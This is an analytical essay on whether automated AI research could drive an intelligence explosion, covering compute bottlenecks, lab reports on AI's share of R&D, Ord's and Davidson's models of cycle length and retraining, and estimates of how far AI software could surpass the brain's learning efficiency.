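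Some improvements also have little effect in small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. The Transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. An appendix to Cunningham's paper illustrates an extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, AI researchers could invent a decade's worth of algorithms in a month but would have to wait for bigger training runs to benefit from them.

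Better judgement about which experiments to run is a stronger reply. If one experiment in ten succeeds, and better researchers could recognise half of the failures beforehand, they would need 55 runs instead of 100 for the same ten successes, so the same chips would produce 1.8 times as many successes. Even perfect foresight would only raise this to ten times. These estimates are generous, because researchers also learn from failed experiments. AI systems seem to be improving at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in a research project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

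A third reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of a language model by 1%. But Whitfill and Wu note that such an efficiency gain applies equally to training the leading model. If a company uses the gain to train a better leading model, an experiment near the new frontier takes as large a share of its chips as before. The gain therefore helps experimental research only to the extent that researchers can still extrapolate from tests well behind the frontier.

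Chan and colleagues also mention approaches that need less computation, and progress that needs no experiments at all. Nobody has measured how much of AI research these could cover. The σ = 0.89 case in my table shows that the replies can matter without removing the bottleneck, because a factor of ten from better judgement and another factor of ten from smaller experiments would together have the same effect as a hundred times more chips.

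### Shortages other than chips

Data may run out before chips do. Cunningham and colleagues name Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have written for the company Mechanize, among those who think a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering of web text and more expensive material for later training. It seems a company can gain from better filtering only once, but AI could help produce the later material, for example by designing practice environments for reinforcement learning. By contrast, Epoch AI argues in a study of language models that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

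Tasks that AI can't do could also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, and it separates improvements in AI efficiency from improvements in capability. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour per chip, but that labour still can't do the tasks that only humans can do, a share that shrinks as capability improves.

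Anthropic has already run into a mild form of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the other parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it is only 1.67 times as fast.

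Progress can also stall because AI improves only some of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI cuts one process's computation to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles, then stops improving until someone works on the other. They expect such "growth spurts" mostly in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Designing a new architecture is harder to automate because testing a design takes so many resources.

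Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from a complaint by several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one test of this by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The estimate is very uncertain, and most of the hours went into ideas that didn't work. METR then let six AI models start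 from the record of March 2026 with budgets of up to $10,000, which should pay for about four percentage points of improvement at the human rate. The models made only small contributions. Experiments in the speedrun are cheap and their results are easy to check, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why the models contributed so little.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, from tools that speed up programming to systems that do AI research by themselves. One researcher at a leading company expected AI tools to make his coding three to five times faster along the way. The researchers disagreed about what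 would happen once AI systems could do research by themselves, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

A professor in the group thought that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove the humans. Limited computing power came up in ten interviews, mostly as a reason a company might keep its best systems for its own research instead of renting them out. A former researcher at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computation might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If that guess is roughly right, a company would move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, until the main shortage was computing power for the experiments those researchers wanted to run.

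These views come only from people who agreed to be interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 they interviewed came through personal networks or earlier participants' recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the events described below.

Forecasters in the same period were cautious about speed. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and AI experts gave a 20% chance. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because a system could do all the work of building its successor and still have to wait for chips.

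None of this measures σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The survey would be cheap and worth doing, but according to the table above, the answers to the first question should be between 1.33 and 1.47 times current progress for every σ from 0.5 to 2.58. Few managers can estimate their own output precisely enough to distinguish between those values of σ. A better experiment would be to give some teams ten or a hundred times as much AI labour with the same number of chips, which laboratories can now try.

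### What the laboratories report

The companies have published a lot in 2026 about how much AI contributes to their research. Nearly all of it is self-reported, and the figures measure different things.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached AL5. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from internal documents such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads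 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

The share of work that Claude leads gives only a rough estimate of the speed-up. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and all other work went on as before, the company would be about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time and the tasks AI leads may be the less important ones.

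Other figures measure inputs to research. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's September report on research acceleration, in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest, $600 buys four hours of a human programmer's time. The chart shows that the researchers, or at least OpenAI, find the agents worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much more the researchers discover.

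The highest recorded speed-ups are staff estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic employees reported a roughly fourfold gain in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and technical workers in a METR survey the following month reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. There are good reasons to discount these estimates. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an Anthropic risk report, also cites the organisation's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

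Anthropic's management reports a smaller speed-up than its staff do. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report says AI has made internal research significantly faster but does not claim that AI has doubled its speed.

The closest thing to an outside check is a study of Anthropic's pace of development that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to computing data, interviews with staff and the results of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing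 power didn't explain the change, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, again with high uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which fits the company's statement in August.

METR thinks the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to verify and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to take more on trust than usual, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in support of its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agreed with many of the findings but defended the cuts, saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a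 roadmap". Still, an outside group with access to internal data found a real acceleration, caused mainly by AI. That is much better evidence than the Slack polls METR also had, in which some employees claimed in October that the latest model made them 12 times faster.

These records don't show whether chips are a bottleneck. Suppose the staff were right that AI quadruples their labour. With computing power growing at its old pace and the equal weights used above, research should go 1.6 times faster if σ is 0.5, twice as fast if it is 1, and 2.25 times faster if it is 2. All three figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Also, no laboratory has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a laboratory that got more AI labour in 2026 usually got more chips too.

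### Whether the loop already sustains itself

A doubled pace could be a single step up or the start of a climb. Cunningham and colleagues try to tell these apart by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing power stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their test multiplies three quantities and checks whether the product is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per gain in ability × gain in ability per gain in efficiency

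The first is the same quantity as r. They set it to 1 because the efficiency of training and the effort going into research have both roughly tripled each year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In past data, each doubling of effective compute added about 4.5 points. So for the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to increase AI's usefulness enough to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

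Hardly anyone has measured the middle quantity, the gain in research productivity per point, so they estimate it from the staff reports. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. If AI has since made research four times as productive, which they think is very likely an overestimate, productivity has risen 9% per point. AI progress would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points to sustain its own acceleration. They conclude that it is probably not doing so at present, although each point seems to raise productivity more than it used to.

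The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. The analysis that uses this assumption also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The loop would then pass the test if the staff's fourfold figure (9% per point) were accurate, but fail if the true gain were twofold (about 4% per point).

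Other evidence suggests the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, r is lower than 1 and each point of ability has to contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they had no figures for the share of a laboratory's budget spent on running AI researchers. CSET complains more generally that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

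Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026). They consider possible shortages of data, chips and experiments but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

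## Why the length of each cycle matters

A loop can speed up by gaining more in each cycle or by completing each cycle sooner. The speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff relies entirely on shorter cycles. Each cycle doubles computing speed, but the first takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so speed reaches infinity after four years.

Changing the gain from each cycle makes little difference if the intervals stay the same. If each cycle added one unit of speed instead of doubling it, speed would still pass every finite level before the end of year four, because infinitely many cycles fit into that time. If every cycle instead took two years but squared the speed, starting from 2, only two cycles would be complete at the end of year four and the speed would be 16. After 20 years the speed would be a number with 309 digits, which is still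 finite.

The series that starts with two years is a simplification. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would halve every two once machine researchers matched the human computer science community. He also made the number of machine researchers depend on spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, a machine workforce equal to the human community, his equations reach infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

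Solomonoff wrote that infinite results like this one usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that the research workforce could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

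### How quickly the cycles have to shrink

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled computers that produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. He tested how far he could weaken his assumptions and still have speed reach infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, as a better algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's effects. This produces singular growth, but he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, growth is singular again, a result that surprised him.

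Ord restates this result in terms of generations of machines. Suppose the first cycle takes two years, and each later generation does the same amount of design work at its own speed. The table shows how many years the cycles take in total.

| Speed of the nth generation, compared with the first | First 10 cycles | First 100 cycles | First million cycles | All cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 200 | 2 million | no limit |
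| n times | 5.9 | 10.4 | 28.8 | no limit |
| n² times | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Doubling every generation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the cycles take 24 months, then 12, 8 and 6. They eventually become shorter than a second, but their total still grows past any limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the cycles take 24 months, then 6, 2.7 and 1.5, and the total never exceeds 3.3 years. For the total to stay finite, speed has to grow only slightly faster than in the first case. The exact threshold is that it must grow faster than n × log n × log log n, and so on through further logarithms.

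### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, every super-exponential curve is also singular, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time. This is because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, as in the bottom row of the table. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), progress is proportional to ability raised to some power, and the time to reach infinity depends on that power. If growth starts at a rate of 100% a year, ability becomes infinite after one year with a power of 2 and after a century with a power of 1.01.

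Other equations give super-exponential growth with no infinity at all. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

where A is ability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The percentage growth rate is now log A, which goes up by the same amount every time A doubles. The doublings therefore take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the time of the first, so their total has no limit, like the second row of the table. A grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the number of digits in A itself grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back.

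Ray Kurzweil, an inventor closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this non-singular kind of growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005), an appendix to one of his books, he derives it in two ways. In the first, knowledge about building computers grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources people devote to computers. Those resources grow exponentially, so knowledge grows doubly exponentially. In the second, knowledge benefits from a network effect. He argues that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes its total value proportional to n log n.

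The first derivation has little to do with self-improvement, since the acceleration comes from a budget that Kurzweil assumes will grow. He also argues from history that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. This doesn't rule out singular growth, because the early part of a curve heading for infinity could look much the same. His stronger reason for rejecting singular growth is that he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

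Ord gives a case in which A log A might describe AI research. In it, A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' work spills over, in proportion to the logarithm of A. He concedes that the case is narrow, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push growth below A log A. If improvements fed back instantly, he would consider the whole category interesting but of little importance.

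### Improvement in steps

Improvements in AI take time to feed back, because each new system must be built before it can help design the next. Ord compares this loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. People often can't hear steps that short, so a smooth equation describes the noise well enough, but the steps in AI research may last months or years.

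Suppose progress is proportional to the square of ability, and ability starts at 1. In a smooth version, dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity after one year. In a stepped version with one cycle a year, the system adds A² at the end of each cycle, so its ability is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four.

A loop whose cycles all take the same time cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains. Only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, whether that is a month or a second.

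Ord's theorem covers loops whose steps vary in length. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains in ability. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

If the cycle times add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles finish by a definite date. If the gains from those cycles also have no finite total, ability passes every level by that date, so growth is singular. If either condition fails, growth isn't singular, however strongly the other is met.

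Ord gives an example on each side of the line. Say the first cycle takes a year in both.

In the first loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2 raised to the current ability. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and reaches roughly 10⁶²⁰ after the fourth cycle, just over two years from the start. It never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the total of the cycle times grows without limit.

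In the second loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, while the total gain grows without limit, so the growth is singular. But after 50 years, ability has risen by only about 69 units.

The first loop is the greater concern for a fast takeoff, even though it never reaches infinity. The theorem classifies growth by what happens at the far end of the curve, which a real process will probably never reach. It is useful in practice because it shows that very steep smooth curves depend on the length of each cycle shrinking towards zero, and a forecaster can check whether actual cycles are shortening this way.

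Doubling times don't work for this check because they combine the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If gains per cycle keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every cycle still takes three months. For example, with r at 3, no duplicated effort and a first doubling of 30 days, Jones's equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 81 days, which is less time than a single training run takes now.

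### How long real cycles take

The loops Ord considers differ enormously in length. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffolding, the software around a model that manages its tools and instructions. It takes months to design a better pretraining process and decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

The shortest loops change the AI system the least. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding still runs the same model, so Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. These figures would be more useful than another staff survey because they would show whether the slow part of the software loop is getting shorter.

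Some sceptics think training time could block a software explosion altogether. If a company has to train each new generation from scratch, better algorithms can't do much until the next run ends. Tom Davidson responds to this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the time, companies released leading models one to two years apart, so the three-month training run was only part of the cycle.

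Davidson replies that better algorithms can shorten training too. When a company finds a method that needs half the computation, it can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. On his median assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The company can use a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run, so that training keeps up with research. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have doubled the pace, the company needs two doublings.

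Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a larger delay. It starts when AI has just automated all AI research, with software improving about ten times faster than in 2025 but training runs still lasting 100 days. In one middle case, software reaches infinity after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, and after 16 months if retraining time is included. If the first run lasts 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months falls to 10. He concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand, or large gains come from improvements that don't require a new model, such as more efficient ways of running the existing one.

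The two calculations differ because the 20% figure is based on gradual automation, in which companies have already shortened their training runs by the time automation is complete. The spreadsheet is based on a sudden jump. Laboratories' reports from 2026 look more like gradual automation, which favours the smaller delay. But the delay would be that small only if companies chose shorter runs over more capable models, and they have normally used efficiency gains to make models more capable.

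Davidson's reply rebuts the claim that retraining stops acceleration, but it is weaker as an estimate of the delay. The spreadsheet keeps adding training to a single model instead of training new ones from scratch, and each day's training immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. Ord's stepped loops suggest that a real wait between generations would add more time. Davidson also assumes that a company can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips, and says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if it can't. In one respect, his 20% estimate overstates the delay, because it treats research and training as taking turns, although researchers can keep working while a model trains.

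Neither calculation includes a minimum training time. Suppose no useful run could take less than a week. Cutting training time from 100 days to a week takes nearly four halvings. At six doublings of efficiency per halving, that requires about 23 doublings, or seven orders of magnitude of software progress. In the extreme scenario, with only two doublings per halving, the company reaches the minimum after about eight doublings. A minimum cycle length therefore most limits the explosions that would otherwise be fastest. Forethought's later simulations include the extra doubling for retraining but no minimum, and their results barely change.

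### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a minimum generation time, and each cycle of that length multiplies ability by a constant factor, an explosion goes through four phases, which he numbers 0 to 3.

In phase 0, humans do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, research is fully automated and the cycles can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace. In phase 3, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

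With a minimum cycle length, growth in Solomonoff's series stays finite but is still very fast. Suppose the cycles take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before, but every later cycle takes one month. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, ability has doubled only six times and is 64 times its starting level. It then doubles every month, so it grows another 4,096-fold over the following year.

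The constant growth factor in phase 2 is a strong assumption because it requires r to stay close to 1. If r stays higher, each month-long cycle should bring a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth remains super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. If r falls lower, progress slows well before the ceiling. Ord says other patterns are possible, and the four phases are best read as an example of how two limits can take effect at different times.

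The ceiling in phase 3 may be lower than any limit on intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best program that could run on the same chips. Missing training data or weaknesses in the first machine could stop progress even earlier. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

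### When infinity is harmless

Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale. The chess gains that Thorstad cites are linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength. Ord doubts that either scale is clearly the right one. Switching to a logarithm doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

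Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Engineers, for example, measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and finally none. Its average run between failures goes from 100 tasks to 1,000 to infinity, but its success rate only goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, so the "singularity" is just a perfect score on one kind of task.

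METR's time horizon behaves similarly. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which a model's success rate drops to half. An infinite horizon would mean the model never fails at the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they are. The model could still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might handle much harder problems with much less computing power.

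Ord raises a related doubt about effective compute, the measure used in most forecasts of a software explosion. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kind of AI good at work that nobody knows how to score automatically, so rapid growth in effective compute is weaker evidence of superintelligence than it appears.

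Automated AI research could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the old pace into every year. Safety researchers and governments would have far less time to respond, and society would have less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones replaced them. A company six months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

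## How much better AI software could become

Nobody knows how good AI software can get, so researchers start from a learner that already exists, the human brain. They estimate how much more computation AI training takes than human learning, then guess how far an ideal learner could surpass the brain.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that AI software could improve by 9 to 17 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a midpoint of 13. The first 5 OOMs would let AI learn as efficiently as a person. The paper puts a brain's computation over a lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-6, a future model, would take about 10²⁹ FLOP if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The 5-OOM gap rests on the rough assumption that each operation in training is as useful as one in a brain.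 The other 4 to 12 OOMs would come from better data and better algorithms than the brain's.

In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11. They start from the first AI that can fully automate AI research and assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP. The distance to the brain is then 4 OOMs instead of 5, or 2 to 6 allowing for uncertainty. They also allow at most 10 OOMs above the brain instead of 12. Each change lowers the midpoint by one.

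The more computation a model needs to reach human level, the less efficient its software is, and the more room there is to improve it. If a company could automate AI research with a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that model would be only 2 OOMs less efficient than the brain. The room for improvement also depends on the starting date. For a simulation that begins with the software of 2025, Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs for the progress they expect before full automation.

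### What could beat the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to learn more efficiently than a human does.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10 |
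| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 |

Human learning has limits that AI could avoid. A human AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to AI. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse adjusts itself using only local information, whereas AI training can adjust a whole network at once. People have to put their thoughts into words to share them, but copies of an AI could share their internal states directly.

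Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000 and multiplying the high ends gives about 10¹⁴, so the range is about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. They admit this part of the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The first row has the widest range. It relies on a 2022 DeepMind result known as Chinchilla, which suggests training a language model on about 20 tokens for every parameter (an adjustable number in the network). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters, but at one data point per second it takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. At that rate, it would need over 60 million years to reach Chinchilla's ratio. If the same rule held for brains, a smaller network with more data could match a brain's performance with about 4.5 OOMs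 less computation.

This calculation gives an implausible result. Taking 4.5 OOMs off 10²⁴ leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A rule for predicting text therefore can't apply to brains unchanged, and Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain's optimal balance might be completely different. They also say that their OOMs refer to gaining ability from the same computation, whereas the 4.5 OOMs are a saving in computation at the same ability. The two are interchangeable only if better software helps equally at every level. The brain may well be short of data, but this calculation is weak evidence for how much that limits it.

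### How much computation a brain does

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP equals 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds. The rate comes mainly from Carlsmith's (2020) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%.

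He used four methods. The most direct was to count signals. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second, and imitating each takes 1 to 100 FLOP, then imitating the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also scaled up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. Third, he calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. Finally, he made an estimate based on how much information brain cells can send each other.

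The ceiling depends heavily on where the brain's computation falls in the range from counting signals. At 10¹³ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning takes 10²² FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP is 6 OOMs less efficient than a person. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the gap is only 2 OOMs. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, the same model would be 100 times more efficient than a person, and the first step of the ceiling estimate would no longer apply.

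Carlsmith also distinguishes several meanings of "the brain's FLOP/s", depending on whether a program must resemble a brain and whether anyone could realistically find it. His central estimate is of the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain. Using it for learning assumes that a program that matches an adult brain at performing tasks can also match a child's brain at learning, with the same number of operations.

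The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn well. That is reasonable for a ceiling, because a child doesn't repeat evolution's search, just as a training run doesn't repeat the research behind its algorithm.

The genome limits how much knowledge babies can inherit, which is a reason to leave evolution out when comparing human learning with AI training. Davidson and Houlden put the genome's capacity at no more than about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, and a company that discovered an equally good starting point could copy it into every later model. The amount of computation evolution used is better evidence about how hard good learning algorithms are to find. If they are hard enough to find, AI research could stall far below the level that software could in principle reach.

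### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to practical physical limits. If he is right, machines that match the brain will have little room left to improve, which limits the potential for a fast takeoff. One commenter objected that takeoff depends on matching the capability of the brain's algorithms, not the efficiency of its hardware.

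The main critique, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes Cannell's claims about energy. One of these is that erasing a bit reliably takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, about 50 times as much by the critique's account of his claim. The critique examines one paper he cites for this, and Cannell replied that he had also cited three others, including work by Rolf Landauer, who discovered the minimum.

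The dispute about energy matters little for the software ceiling, which depends on how many operations learning takes, not on how much energy each one uses. Cannell lists learning efficiency among his measures, but says he doesn't directly address software efficiency, meaning how well the algorithms a brain learns suit important tasks.

If no algorithm could learn better than the brain's, the last four rows of the table would no longer apply. The three data rows would still multiply to a factor of between 90 and 300,000,000, or about 2 to 8.5 OOMs, because even a perfect learner benefits from more and better data. To show that software has almost no room to improve on the brain, Cannell would also have to show that human experience is close to the best possible training data, which is hard to believe.

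### How many years of progress that represents

Researchers usually measure software progress by how quickly the training computation needed for a given ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. To separate better software from bigger training runs, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in training computation but share a training method and data. The equation is

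ability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is how much ability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the software. The Llama families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computation needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. The original family gives a fivefold annual gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the error bars run from 1 to 50. If extra computation helps less, the method attributes more of the progress to software.

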